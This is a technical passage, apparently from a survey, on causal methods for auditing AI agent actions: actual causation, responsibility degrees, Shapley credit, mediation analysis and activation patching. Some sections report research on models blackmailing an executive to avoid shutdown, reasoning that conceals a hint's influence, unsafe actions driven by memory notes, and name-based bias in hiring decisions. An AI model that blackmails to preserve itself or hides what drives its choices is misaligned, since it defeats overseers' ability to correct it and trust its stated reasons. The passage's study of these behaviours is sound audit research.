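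The 2005 version can wrongly count votes for a losing candidate as causes of the winner's victory. If candidate A beats candidate B by 17 votes to 2, only A's voters are causes of the victory. Add a candidate C who gets no votes, and B's two voters become causes as well. This happens because the definition allows a contingency in which eight of A's voters switch to C, leaving 9 votes for A, 2 for B and 8 for C. If one of B's voters then switched to C, A and C would tie, so in this contingency that voter's support for B helps A to win. The 2015 version does not allow such hypothetical votes.

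A further objection to every version is that the verdict depends on which variables the model includes. In Halpern's example, either lightning or a dropped match would have started a forest fire, which is the same structure as DUPLICATE. Suppose we add the variable "the match started the fire without lightning", and the fire occurs if there is lightning or if this variable is true. In the new model only the lightning is a cause, though nothing about the fire has changed. An auditor could rule out file 2 as a cause in the same way, by adding a variable for "file 2 supplied the number because file 1 did not".

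Halpern considers this a feature, because the choice of variables expresses what people want to know about how the fire started. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* likewise observes that disputes about causes are often disputes about the model, and that a formal model at least makes the disagreement explicit. That is a fair reply in philosophy, but in an audit, where a company may be defending itself, each variable should also correspond to something that the log records or a re-run can test. "The agent opened file 2" meets that standard, but "The model relied on file 1 and only had file 2 in reserve" would need evidence from inside the model to meet it.

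Whether something counts as a cause can also depend on which other values were possible. In Halpern's pollution example, one company dumps 100 kilograms into a river, another dumps 60, and 80 are enough to kill the fish. Under the 2015 version, only the larger polluter is a cause. Under the earlier versions, the smaller one also counts as a cause if the larger could have dumped 30 kilograms, but not if its only choices were 0 and 100. An auditor similarly has to decide what could have replaced an input.

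One counterexample applies to all three versions. A bodyguard puts an antidote in a victim's coffee. An assassin then adds poison, but only because the antidote is there, perhaps to make the bodyguard look good. The victim survives. If we hold the poison fixed, the victim would have died without the antidote, so the bodyguard counts as having caused the survival, even though the assassin would not have added the poison without the antidote.

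Halpern's reply is to exclude contingencies that are less normal than what happened, such as the assassin poisoning the coffee without the antidote, which contradicts the story. *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (Halpern, 2008) had already concluded that structural equations alone could not capture causation and had added a theory of defaults. Excluding abnormal contingencies can cause a problem for auditors, because freezing recorded steps can put an agent in a state it would hardly ever reach, such as having no account number and not looking for one. A strict normality rule might therefore forbid the test that identifies file 1 in the backup version.

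### Degree of responsibility

A verdict of "cause" makes no distinction between one of two sufficient files and one of fifty. Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, therefore defined a degree of responsibility. If $X$ is a cause of an outcome under the original definition, its degree is

$$\frac{1}{k+1},$$

where $k$ is the smallest number of other variables whose values must change before the outcome depends on $X$ alone. If $X$ is not a cause, the degree is 0.

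In DUPLICATE, one change (removing file 2) makes the payment depend on file 1, so $k = 1$ and each file has a degree of 1/2. In the cross-check version, the payment already depends on each file, so $k = 0$ and each has a degree of 1. In Chockler and Halpern's election example, if a candidate wins 11–0, five other voters must switch before any one vote is decisive, so each voter has a degree of 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, each of the candidate's six voters has a degree of 1.

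These degrees are not shares of a total. The eleven voters' degrees add up to 11/6, and the two files' degrees in the cross-check version add up to 2. A degree expresses how close an input came to being decisive. (Chockler and Halpern define blame separately, taking into account what a person knew beforehand.)

Chockler and Halpern's formula counts how many variables change and ignores how large or likely the changes are. The 2014 paper *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* considers two voters who control 8 and 3 votes, all cast for the winner. The smaller voter is decisive only if the larger one splits its votes so that the winner gets 3, 4 or 5 of them. The formula counts any such split as a single change and gives the smaller voter a degree of responsibility of one half. An alternative in the paper counts how many of the larger voter's eight possible changes would make the smaller voter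 decisive, which gives 3/8. Another alternative assigns weights to the variables. The paper leaves open which variant would suit the law.

The degree can also depend on which contingencies the auditor allows. In the model that records whose rock hit the bottle, Suzy's degree is 1 if the auditor allows the supposition that she does not throw and Billy's rock still misses. If the auditor rejects that as too far-fetched, her degree is 1/2. File 1's degree in the backup version can likewise be 1 or 1/2. An auditor who reports a degree should therefore also report the contingency used to calculate it.

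### Dividing credit with the Shapley value

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 to divide the proceeds of cooperation. For an audit, let $N$ be the set of $n$ inputs under investigation and $v(S)$ the probability of the action when only the inputs in $S$ are present, with the rest of the context unchanged. Imagine adding the inputs one at a time in a random order. Input $i$'s Shapley value is the average amount by which its arrival raises the probability:

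$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

In DUPLICATE, whichever file arrives first raises the probability from 0 to 1, and the other adds nothing. Each file comes first in half of the orders, so each gets one half. With the other probabilities used above (0.95 with both files, 0.8 with one, 0 with neither), each file gets the average of 0.8 and 0.15, which is 0.475. Deleting one file would lower the probability by only 0.15.

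*Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values* (2025) applies the method to the documents behind an AI-written summary and lists the conditions it meets. The shares add up to the total effect, documents that contribute equally to every combination get equal shares, and a document that never contributes gets nothing. The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies these three conditions and a fourth, additivity.

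Equal shares can conceal how the inputs work together. In the cross-check version, the file that arrives second raises the probability from 0 to 1, so each file again gets one half. An auditor who reports only the shares cannot tell a case where removing one file would have prevented the payment from a case where it would not. The underlying probabilities do distinguish them. The quantity

$$v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{1\}) - v(\{2\}) + v(\varnothing)$$

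is −1 in DUPLICATE, where the files are redundant, and +1 in the cross-check version, where each needs the other. The remedy is to report this figure beside the shares.

The shares also depend on which inputs are included in the division. The agent would not have paid without the user's request. If the request is included along with the two files in DUPLICATE, it gets 2/3 and each file gets 1/6, so the files' combined share falls from 1 to 1/3. The shares also depend on how inputs are grouped. Suppose an attacker planted the false number in nine documents and a careless employee typed it into a tenth. If each document counts separately, each gets 1/10, so the attacker's documents get 9/10 in total. If the documents are grouped by author, the attacker's group and the employee's document each get 1/2.

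Lawyers treat the oxygen in a forest fire as a background condition rather than a cause, and an auditor can treat an ordinary request the same way by leaving it in every re-run. The auditor should choose the groups based on the complaint under investigation, before seeing the shares.

In the backup version, the agent never read file 2, but a Shapley calculation that restarts the agent still gives file 2 half the credit, because the agent would have read it if file 1 had been missing. Dividing the credit only among inputs that were in the context avoids this. *Fair Document Valuation* does the equivalent by giving no credit to any document that the summary did not use.

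| | DUPLICATE | Cross-check version | Backup version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete one file and restart | Neither file | Both files | Neither file |
| NESS | Both files | Both files | File 1 |
| Halpern–Pearl, 2001 and 2005 | Both files | Both files | File 1 |
| Halpern–Pearl, 2015 | The pair; each file is part of a cause | Both files | File 1 |
| Degree of responsibility | 1/2 each | 1 each | File 1: 1 or 1/2; file 2: 0 |
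| Shapley value, with restarts | 1/2 each | 1/2 each | 1/2 each |

The number of runs required is a practical obstacle to all of these methods. Forty inputs have 780 pairs, 9,880 triples and about a trillion subsets in total, and each subset would need repeated runs. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026), which computes Shapley-style scores for retrieved documents, finds exact calculation feasible only for small numbers of them. It also warns against assuming that documents are independent, since those retrieved for one question tend to overlap. Searching for copied content can reduce the number of runs. If two files contain the same account number, the auditor can delete them together without trying every pair. Inputs that influence the agent in the same way but use different words are harder to find with this search.

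Some systems divide credit between overlapping sources unequally. *MaxShapley* (2025), a method for crediting the sources of AI search answers, uses a language model to score how well each source supports each point. When sources share a point, the more relevant one gets more credit. This may be a fair way to reward publishers, but an auditor who used these scores would be judging what the files contain instead of testing whether they affected the agent's action.

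### Causes in the logs of interacting programs

The definitions so far need a list of variables and equations. Datta, Garg and colleagues (2015), in *Program Actions as Actual Causes*, start from a log of several programs exchanging messages, in which something has violated a security rule. They find the cause in two phases:

1. Find a minimal sufficient part of the log. This part contains an opening stretch of each program's steps, possibly an empty one. It is sufficient if every possible run that includes those steps, with the same exchanges of messages, also contains the violation. It is minimal if no shorter part will do. Datta and colleagues call it a Lamport cause, after the computer scientist Leslie Lamport, whose ordering of events in distributed systems they use.
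2. Remove the steps that merely let the run proceed. The method replaces a step with a dummy that returns an arbitrary value. If the violation still occurs whatever the value is, the step was only a "progress enabler". When no further step can go, the remaining steps are an actual cause.

For example, a four-line program sets $x$ to 1, $y$ to 2 and $z$ to 3, and then sends $x$, although a rule forbids sending the number 1. The first phase keeps all four lines because each comes before the violation or is part of it. The second phase removes the lines for $y$ and $z$.

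Their main example resembles DUPLICATE, with three sources instead of two. A user logging in to a server receives an encryption key that supposedly belongs to it. The user asks three notaries, services that confirm who owns a key, and accepts the key if at least two confirm it. The key really belongs to an attacker, but all three notaries confirm it. The user sends the password, and the attacker decrypts it and gets into the account.

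Changing any one notary's answer would have made no difference, so the simple test identifies none of the three as a cause. The first phase keeps all three answers, because the user's program waits for each of them before continuing. In the second phase, any one answer can take any value without affecting the majority. This gives three independent causes, each made up of the attacker, the user, the server and a different pair of notaries. Each notary therefore belongs to two of the causes.

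The user is part of all three causes despite having followed the rules exactly. Datta and colleagues distinguish causing a violation from breaking a rule, and they use the film *Flight* to illustrate the reverse case, in which someone breaks the rules without causing the violation. A pilot drinks and takes cocaine before flying, but the plane goes into a dive because maintenance staff had not replaced a worn part. The pilot might lose a licence for breaking the rules, while someone whose fault caused deaths might go to prison.

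The server in the notary example falls between these cases. It departs from its prescribed program by exchanging extra messages with another user, but the prescribed program would also have taken the steps that belong to the cause. Datta and colleagues call such a program a harmless deviant and propose removing it before assigning blame. A payment agent would be in a similar position if it opened a file without permission and then made the same payment it would have made anyway.

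They prove that every violation of a broad class of rules has at least one cause under their definition. The proof covers programs in a small language without branches or loops. The method requires the programs' code, and they acknowledge that investigators may not have it for a malicious program.

The second phase is also difficult to apply to a language model, because the violation must occur whatever value replaces a removed step. If file 1 in DUPLICATE could contain anything, it could contain an instruction not to pay, and the agent might obey it. Taken literally, the definition would then keep both files in a single cause. An auditor could limit the replacements to neutral text, and each file would then be an independent cause, as expected.

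### Sharing credit among an agent's steps

Shah's Causal Agent Replay applies some of these ideas to the steps of an agent's run. Resampling one step also resamples every later step, so Shah's rule is to name the latest step that still has an effect.

That rule works when one decision determined the outcome. When two steps jointly cause a failure, testing one step at a time can overstate or understate each step's effect. If the test keeps the other step's recorded bad action, each step looks fully responsible, and their effects add up to about 2. If the test also resamples the other step, each may look irrelevant.

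Shah divides the credit with the Shapley value, using steps in place of inputs. The value $v(S)$ is the probability of failure when the steps in $S$ keep their recorded actions and the model chooses the actions at the other steps again. The software estimates the shares from random orders of the steps, pairing each order with its reverse. It runs new simulations each time it needs $v(S)$, because reusing earlier estimates would make the confidence intervals too narrow.

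Shah tested this on an artificial run with a known answer. It has three steps, and the outcome is bad only if two particular steps both go wrong. The total effect to divide is $1 - q^2 = 0.91$, which implies that a resampled step goes wrong again with probability $q = 0.3$. Each of the two steps should then get

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[(0.3 - 0.09) + (1 - 0.3)\bigr] = 0.455.$$

The software's estimates were 0.44 and 0.45, with a value near zero for the third step. Together the three estimates came to 0.909.

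With the same numbers, the single-step method over-counts a joint failure. Resampling the earlier of the two steps also resamples the later one, so the probability of failure drops from 1 to 0.09, an effect of 0.91. Resampling only the later step lowers it to 0.3, an effect of 0.70. The two effects add up to 1.61, far more than the total. Shah reports this kind of over-counting and gives it as a reason for including both methods. The rule of naming the latest step would pick out only the later one, although the two are equally responsible.

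The survey *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) describes Causal Agent Replay as using Shapley values to detect redundancy and synergy between events. Shapley values alone cannot tell redundancy from synergy, since two steps get equal shares whether they are redundant or mutually dependent. The auditor would also have to look at $v(S)$.

Shah's validation uses only synthetic models. Recovering a planted answer is a necessary check on the calculation, but it does not show how well the method works on a real agent with dozens of steps. The demonstrations also use simulated tools, because re-running a real refund or payment would move money again.

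*CausalFlow* has a language model propose up to three corrected versions of each step, whereas Causal Agent Replay lets the same model choose again. A step scores 1 if any corrected version turns the failed run into a success, and 0 otherwise. A score of 1 therefore means that a better step could have rescued the run, even if the agent would almost never have taken that step.

When a failure requires two errors, correcting either one rescues the run, so both score 1 rather than splitting the credit. When either error alone would have been enough, correcting one leaves the other in place, and both may score 0. In DUPLICATE, replacing just one of the steps that read file 1 and file 2 would probably change nothing. Correcting the account number in the payment call would fix the outcome, so *CausalFlow* might well identify the payment and miss both files.

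On four benchmarks covering arithmetic, programming, web research and medical browsing, *CausalFlow* repaired 555 of 1,299 failed runs, or 42.7%. In most of the repaired runs, only one or two steps scored 1. On the two browsing benchmarks, a language model predicted whether the corrected run would succeed. People checked 30 repairs on each and found that 90.9% were genuine on one benchmark and 86.2% on the other.

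The prompts for proposing repairs also included the correct answer, with an instruction not to use it directly. Without the answer, the repair rate fell by 21 percentage points on the web-research benchmark and 6 on the medical one, but hardly changed in arithmetic and rose slightly in programming. Some steps in the browsing tasks may therefore have scored 1 because the repairing model knew the answer. The repair rate is useful evidence that local corrections can fix many failed runs, but it does not measure how often *CausalFlow* finds the step that caused the failure.

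## Dependence along a path: causal mediation

In RELAY, the second agent's payment depends on a document that this agent never read. An auditor can confirm the dependence by correcting the document and rerunning both agents, but that test would not show how the false account number reached the payment. The memory note is the obvious route, but there may be others, such as a message between the agents or a copy of the document in a shared folder. Causal mediation analysis estimates how much of an input's effect travels along each route.

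The intermediate step under study is called the mediator. In an agent it could be a summary, a memory note, another agent's message or the model's own written reasoning. A company that wants to prevent a second wrong payment has to decide where to put a check, and a check on a route that carries little of the effect will achieve little. (Lawyers ask a related question when somebody else's act comes between a wrong and the harm.)

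### Total, direct and indirect effects

Let $X$ be the input, $x$ its actual version, and $x^*$ a reference version, such as the same file with the correct account number. Let $M$ be the mediator, and let $Y$ be 1 if the agent takes the action and 0 if it doesn't. $M(x)$ is the mediator that results from input $x$, and $Y(x, m)$ is the outcome if we set the input to $x$ and the mediator to $m$. $E$ is the average over runs, so $E[Y]$ is the probability that the agent takes the action.

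- The total effect is the change in the action's probability when the input changes and every later step is free to respond:

$$TE = E[Y(x, M(x))] - E[Y(x^*, M(x^*))].$$

- The controlled direct effect is the change when the input changes but the auditor holds the mediator at a chosen value $m$:

$$CDE(m) = E[Y(x, m)] - E[Y(x^*, m)].$$

- The natural direct effect is the change when the input changes but the mediator stays as it would have been with the reference input:

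$$NDE = E[Y(x, M(x^*))] - E[Y(x^*, M(x^*))].$$

- The natural indirect effect is the change when the input stays at its reference version but the mediator becomes what the actual input would have produced:

$$NIE = E[Y(x^*, M(x))] - E[Y(x^*, M(x^*))].$$

The epidemiologists Robins and Greenland defined the third of these in 1992 as the "pure" direct effect. *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015) notes that Pearl later adopted the definition and renamed the effect "natural". Pearl's *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2013, first published in 2001) explains why the list has no controlled indirect effect. Holding the mediator fixed closes the indirect route and leaves the direct one open, but an auditor can't hold any variable fixed to close only the direct route.

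Restarting an agent from an edited input measures the total effect, while teacher-forced replay, which keeps the later recorded steps, measures a controlled direct effect. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) adds that the environment can also be a mediator. If an agent's mistake has already changed some files, and the auditor repairs the agent's history but not the files, the re-run measures only the effect of what the agent was shown. To measure the total effect, the auditor has to restart from before the mistake.

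### RELAY in numbers

In the recorded run of RELAY, the second agent never opened the document. Suppose, though, that the document is a file in a shared folder where the second agent sometimes finds it. Suppose also that the false number appears in an old email, so mistakes can happen even when the file is correct. The first agent writes the false number into the note with probability 0.8 if it read the bad file and 0.1 if it read a corrected one. The second agent then pays the wrong account with these probabilities:

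| | False note | No false note |
|---|---|---|
| Bad file | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Corrected file | 0.7 | 0.1 |

With the bad file, the overall probability of a wrong payment is

$$0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.3 = 0.78,$$

and with the corrected file it is

$$0.1 \times 0.7 + 0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.16.$$

The total effect is therefore 0.62. The bad file adds 0.2 to the probability whether or not the note is false, so the controlled direct effect is 0.20 at both values of the note, and the natural direct effect is also 0.20. For the natural indirect effect, the file stays correct while the probability of a false note rises from 0.1 to 0.8. A false note then adds 0.6 to the probability of a wrong payment, which gives

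$$(0.8 - 0.1) \times (0.7 - 0.1) = 0.42.$$

About two thirds of the file's effect runs through the note. The same probabilities predict what different checks would achieve in runs where the bad file is present, if each check worked perfectly:

| Check | Probability of a wrong payment |
|---|---|
| None | 0.78 |
| Keep the second agent from seeing the bad file | 0.58 |
| Remove false notes before the second agent loads them | 0.30 |
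| Both of these | 0.10 |
| Correct the file before either agent reads it | 0.16 |

If the company can run only one check on the second agent, it should check the notes. The benefit of that check is 0.48, not 0.42, because it also removes false notes that the first agent would have written without the bad file. *A further critique of the analytic strategy of adjusting for covariates*, an epidemiology paper, similarly warns that if half of an exposure's effect runs through an intermediate step, blocking that step will not necessarily prevent half of the resulting cases.

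These are averages over possible runs. The log shows that the second agent did not open the file in the recorded run, so the file could not have carried any influence and only the note is left to investigate. The averages are more useful for deciding what to change before the next run.

A real note can have as large an effect as the invented one. In *The Memory Trap* (2026), agents went through harmless interactions, wrote notes about them to memory, and later faced situations in which they could act unsafely. Claude Sonnet 4.6 acted unsafely about 80% of the time with its own note, compared with at most 3% without any memory. Claude Fable 5 did so about 5% of the time with a note. The researchers also gave agents the raw transcript in place of the note, and whether the note or the transcript did more harm varied by model. An auditor therefore can't assume that the share of an effect that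 runs through a note in one model will be the same in another.

### When the routes interact

In the example, the direct and indirect effects add up to the total because the bad file adds the same amount whatever the note contains. Suppose instead that the second agent compares the file with the note and usually pays only if they agree. The probability of a wrong payment is 0.9 with both and 0.1 otherwise. The total effect is now

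$$(0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1) - 0.1 = 0.64.$$

The natural direct effect is only 0.08, because the bad file has an effect only when a false note agrees with it, and a corrected file seldom leads to a false note. The natural indirect effect is 0, because a false note has no effect when the file is correct. The remaining 0.56 comes from the two routes acting together.

*An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (Robins, Richardson and Shpitser, 2020) gives the two standard ways of assigning this remainder. One adds it to the indirect effect, so the note accounts for 0.56 of the 0.64, and the other adds it to the direct effect, so the note accounts for none of it. Both are arithmetically correct, and a company and its supplier could each choose the one that suits them, so an auditor should report the joint part separately.

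Subtracting a controlled direct effect from the total effect doesn't avoid the problem. With a false note in place, the controlled direct effect is 0.8, so the subtraction would give an indirect effect of −0.16, as if the note had protected the company. According to *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data*, the result of this subtraction has no meaningful causal interpretation when the input and the mediator interact.

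### Mixtures that never occur in one run

The natural direct effect includes the term $Y(x, M(x^*))$. In RELAY, this is what the second agent would do if it had access to the bad file but received the note the first agent would have written after reading the corrected file. No ordinary run contains this combination, because each run uses either the bad file or the corrected one. Statisticians call such a quantity "cross-world".

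This is a serious difficulty in medicine. Robins and colleagues explain that to observe the combination in a patient, researchers would have to withhold the treatment, record the mediator, and then treat the same patient with the mediator held at the recorded value. The first half of the experiment usually makes the second half impossible. Measuring a controlled effect requires only a four-group experiment in which researchers randomly assign both the treatment and the mediator.

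Some epidemiologists prefer controlled effects for this reason, and because they correspond to policies. *A further critique* uses the example of hormone therapy, mammograms and breast cancer. A health service could use an estimate of the therapy's effect if every woman had a mammogram, but the effect if every woman had the mammograms she would have chosen without the therapy corresponds to a policy nobody could carry out.

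Pearl replies that some questions are about natural effects, whether or not those effects are easy to measure. In an American discrimination case, the court asked whether the employer would have acted the same way "had the employee been of a different race" and all else had been equal. "All else" means the qualifications this person actually had, not a level that a statistician picked. Pearl describes controlled effects as prescriptive and natural ones as attributional. In an audit, the controlled effect is more useful for designing a check, while the natural effects come closer to showing how much each path contributed to the action.

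Robins and colleagues offer a way to have both by splitting the treatment into parts, an approach that suits agents unusually well. Suppose that nicotine harms the heart only by raising blood pressure, and that the other toxins in cigarettes harm it only in other ways. Then a smoker of nicotine-free cigarettes has the toxins of a smoker and the blood pressure of a non-smoker. The cross-world mixture now describes an ordinary person whom researchers can observe.

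An auditor can split the file in RELAY in the same way, by giving each agent its own copy. If only the second agent's copy is bad, the probability of a wrong payment is

$$0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.3 = 0.36,$$

which is 0.20 above the 0.16 for two corrected copies. If only the first agent's copy is bad, the probability is 0.58, or 0.42 above it. These are the natural direct and indirect effects, and the auditor has obtained them from runs that really took place. The method requires that the first agent's copy affect the payment only through the note. If the first agent also emailed the false number to the second, the experiment would credit the email's effect to the note.

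### What the auditor has to assume

Andrews and Didelez (2020), in *Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis*, set out the conditions under which data on inputs, mediators and outcomes determine the natural effects. For RELAY, they amount to these:

1. Nothing unmeasured affects both the version of the file and the note, or both the version of the file and the payment.
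2. Nothing unmeasured affects both the note and the payment.
3. The file does not itself affect some third thing that influences both the note and the payment.
4. More generally, $Y(x, m)$ is statistically independent of $M(x^*)$. How the second agent would respond to the bad file and a given note must be unrelated to which note the first agent would have written after a corrected file.

With old logs, all of these are doubtful. A tight deadline, for example, might make the first agent save a number without checking it and the second agent pay without checking. The note and the payment would then be correlated even if neither influenced the other.

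An auditor who can rerun the agents meets the first condition by editing the file and leaving the rest of the starting state unchanged. For controlled effects, the auditor meets the second by writing the note by hand. Few studies of people can meet either condition as cleanly.

The third condition can fail even in a re-run. Suppose the bad file looks official enough that the first agent marks the supplier as "verified" in a shared task list. The mark makes this agent more likely to save the number, and later makes the second agent more likely to pay, so it lies both on a path through the note and on a path around it. To measure the natural direct effect, an auditor can manually give the second agent the task list from the run with the bad file and the note from the run with the corrected one, but both runs should use the same random numbers. As Andrews and Didelez explain, the two versions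 of such an intermediate factor share their chance influences, and separate runs with fresh random numbers lose that connection.

The fourth condition can fail without any such factor. Andrews and Didelez imagine a gene that slows people's walking unless they have knee surgery, and worsens scarring if they do. It never affects walking speed and scarring in the same person under the same treatment, so an experiment that assigned both surgery and walking speed would not detect it. Yet it links how fast a patient would walk without surgery to how happy the patient would be after surgery. For agents, the equivalent would be a feature of the task that affects the first agent only when the file is correct, and the second only when it is bad. This is a risk when the auditor averages over many different tasks. The risk is much smaller when every re-run starts from the same recorded state, because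 only the sampling varies.

If the auditor isn't willing to make the fourth assumption, the probabilities still limit the answer. Write $q_m$ for the probability of note $m$ with the corrected file, $p_m$ for the probability of a wrong payment with the bad file and note $m$, and $p^*$ for the overall probability with the corrected file. Then

$$\sum_m \max(0,\, q_m + p_m - 1) - p^* \;\le\; NDE \;\le\; \sum_m \min(q_m,\, p_m) - p^*.$$

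For RELAY, this puts the natural direct effect between 0.04 and 0.24, which leaves between 0.38 and 0.58 for the effect through the note, so the effect through the note is larger anywhere in that range.

Robins and Greenland observed in 1992 that one could check the cross-world assumption with a "crossover trial without carryover effects", in which a person goes through one condition, returns exactly to the earlier state, and then goes through the other. Such a trial is rarely possible with people, but replaying an agent fits the description quite well, provided the restored state is complete. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested replay with a fixed program in place of the agent and tools that failed at random. Runs resumed from byte-identical snapshots diverged from the original run in 9 of 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 of 24 when they failed 20% of the time. The snapshots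 lacked the position of the random number generator, and restoring it removed every difference.

### Written reasoning as a mediator

Most current agents write some reasoning before they act, so reasoning is a possible mediator for nearly every input. Someone reading the reasoning may notice an input's effect if it passes through the reasoning, but the written reasons may not explain the action if the effect bypasses them.

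The same split works here. The auditor can let the model write its reasoning with the input present, then remove the input and have the model continue from that reasoning. This corresponds to $Y(x^*, M(x))$, the main term in the natural indirect effect. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, did it with multiple-choice questions and a misleading hint that a professor favoured a particular wrong answer:

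1. They asked a small reasoning model each question 100 times with the hint and 100 times without it. They kept 40 questions on which the hint raised the share of hinted answers by at least 10 percentage points.
2. For each question, they picked one piece of reasoning that ended in the hinted answer without ever mentioning the hint.
3. They cut the reasoning off after the first sentence, then after the second, and so on. They attached each fragment to the question without the hint and sampled 100 continuations.

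The model gave the hinted answer more often as the fragment got longer, usually with no sudden jump at any one sentence. The hint seems to have worked by slightly shifting many small choices. For instance, the model wrote "Wait", which often introduces second thoughts, 30% less often with the hint than without it. An auditor searching the reasoning for a mention of the hint would have found none, although the reasoning carried at least part of the hint's effect.

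It is less clear how much of the hint's effect passes through the reasoning. Macar and colleagues chose only reasoning that had ended in the hinted answer, and such reasoning would probably push a model towards that answer even if it had been written without a hint. A proper estimate of the natural indirect effect would compare a random sample of reasoning written with the hint to a random sample written without it.

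The same paper does estimate a share for a different input, the name on a résumé. Qwen3-8B decided whether to interview job candidates whose résumés were identical except for names suggesting a Black woman or a white man. On average over eight résumés, the sentences that appeared in the reasoning accounted for 77.5% of the name's effect on the decision. This figure comes from a regression on the model's ordinary output, without intervention, so it relies on the assumption that nothing else links the sentences to the decision. The result was statistically significant for five of the eight.

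### Which sentences matter

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) tested which sentences in a model's reasoning matter to its answer. They took ten mathematics problems that a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and collected one correct and one incorrect solution to each. For each sentence, they sampled 100 continuations that kept it and 100 that started just before it, then compared the answers. They counted a replacement sentence only if its meaning differed from the original, because they could learn little from a paraphrase. The solutions averaged 144 sentences, so testing every sentence of one would take around 14,000 continuations.

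When Bogdan and colleagues used resampling, sentences that set a plan or expressed doubt had more effect on the answer than sentences that recalled a fact or did a calculation. When they instead interrupted the model after each sentence and made it answer immediately, calculations had the most effect. The results differ because the plan often determines which calculation follows, so the calculation is necessary for the answer but leaves little to decide. An auditor can use the interruption test to find where a wrong number appeared, and resampling to find where the agent chose the approach that led to it.

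Resampling measures a sentence's total effect, including its effect through later sentences. To isolate direct effects, Bogdan and colleagues blocked the model's attention to one sentence and measured how the model's predictions for each later sentence changed. The two measures agreed only modestly, with an average correlation of 0.20 over all pairs of sentences and 0.34 for pairs fewer than five sentences apart. Some disagreement is expected because the two methods measure different effects and resampling is noisy.

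A removed idea can also reappear later in the reasoning, so Macar and colleagues resampled repeatedly until a sentence's content stopped coming back. They applied this to a test scenario in which models sometimes blackmail an executive who plans to shut them down. Sentences about self-preservation were the easiest to remove, and removing them hardly changed how often the models chose blackmail. Sentences that formed a plan had a larger effect. An investigator who quoted the self-preservation sentences as the motive would have been relying on some of the least influential text in the log.

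### Editing the reasoning

Editing a step by hand is cheaper than resampling it. Khanzadeh (2026), in *Project Ariadne*, had software reverse the logic of the first reasoning step of an agent based on GPT-4o, then let the agent write the remaining steps and answer. A second model judged whether the answer had changed. It stayed essentially the same in 92% of cases for general knowledge, 96% for science and 20% for mathematics. Khanzadeh concludes that much of the reasoning is "theater" and that the answers come from what the model already knows. (The paper gives its sample as 500 questions in one place and 30 pieces of reasoning in another, so the percentages may be imprecise.)

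That conclusion goes further than the experiment supports. An agent that notices a false statement about climate science and corrects it two steps later is using its reasoning, and Khanzadeh reports that this often happened. The test measures the total effect of one planted error when any later step can correct it.

The result is very different when the agent has no chance to repair the error. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a model moving through a small grid to reach a goal in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*. They combined the description of one position with part of the reasoning from another, where the agent had chosen a different move, and made the model choose a move immediately. The model assigned a probability of 0.60 to 0.67 to the move that matched the borrowed reasoning, and only 0.13 to 0.17 to the move it had made from the described position. In a second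 test, they added one sentence saying that the model's second choice was correct. The model switched every time if its first choice had a probability below 0.7, and 62.5% of the time if the probability was 0.95 or more. A neutral sentence changed the choice in about 10% of cases.

The effect of an edit also depends on where its wording comes from. Macar and colleagues inserted sentences expressing doubt or ethical concern into the reasoning of models that were heading for blackmail. Sentences written by hand or borrowed from other runs had little effect on the outcome. Sentences with a similar meaning, obtained by resampling the model at that point, had much larger effects and sometimes eliminated the blackmail. Models often ignored or overrode text that did not fit what came before. If a handwritten edit to an agent's reasoning changes nothing, the auditor should try resampled alternatives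 before concluding that the step had no influence. Anthropic has made edits of this kind to the reasoning in transcripts of real incidents.

Many agents fill in a checklist or write a query before they decide. *Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk et al., 2026) tested whether the decision depends on that intermediate step, using tasks in which a fixed rule turns the step into the answer. In one task, a model marks a chemistry student's work against a list of true-or-false items and then gives the score, so if an item is flipped, only one new score is correct. Across twelve models and four sets of tasks, the answers were often consistent with the models' own intermediate steps but failed to follow edited ones. On three of the four sets, the share of consistent cases fell by around 18 to 23 percentage points when the answer also had to match after the edit. For the largest model, with 235 billion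 parameters, the share fell from 74% to 16% on predicting the output of code, apparently because the model could work out the answer from the code without the intermediate steps.

When the model only had to pass the checklist to a tool that calculated the answer, the gap fell below 3 percentage points in most combinations of model and task. Stronger instructions to follow the checklist helped little. A company that wants to rely on checks of memory notes could similarly have software copy the account number from an approved record into the payment, instead of letting the model choose it.

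These experiments mostly concern answers to questions, and there is less evidence about tool calls. *Evaluating the Causal Effect of Chain-of-Thought on Groundedness in Tool-Use Agents*, presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, proposes a design that an audit could use. The design keeps the evidence from the tools fixed and compares full reasoning, edited reasoning and no reasoning, to test whether particular steps make the final answer more likely to be supported by the evidence.

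### Mediation inside the network

The mediator can also be part of the model's internal computation. At each layer, a language model represents each token as a list of numbers, its activations. In 2020, Vig and colleagues applied mediation analysis to activations in a study of gender bias. The method is now a standard tool under the name activation patching, according to *Do Factual Recall Mechanisms Carry over from Text to Speech* (2026), which describes three runs:

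1. In the clean run, the model receives the original text, and the researcher saves its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, the model receives an altered text, which makes the original output less likely.
3. In the restored run, the model receives the altered text again, but the researcher replaces one component's activations with those from the clean run.

The indirect effect through that component is the probability of the original output in the third run minus its probability in the second. This is the natural indirect effect defined above, with the altered text as $x^*$. For SWITCH, an auditor would save the activations from a run with the web page, insert some of them into a run without it, and see whether the instant wire became likely again.

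Recent work applies the method to decisions that matter for agents. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) reports a pattern of activations behind the decision to call a tool at all, which carries over between tools and subject areas. *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (2026) studies how a source's authority affects whether a model accepts what the source says over what it learned in training. It pairs prompts that differ in the source's authority and swaps only the component of the activations that represents authority:

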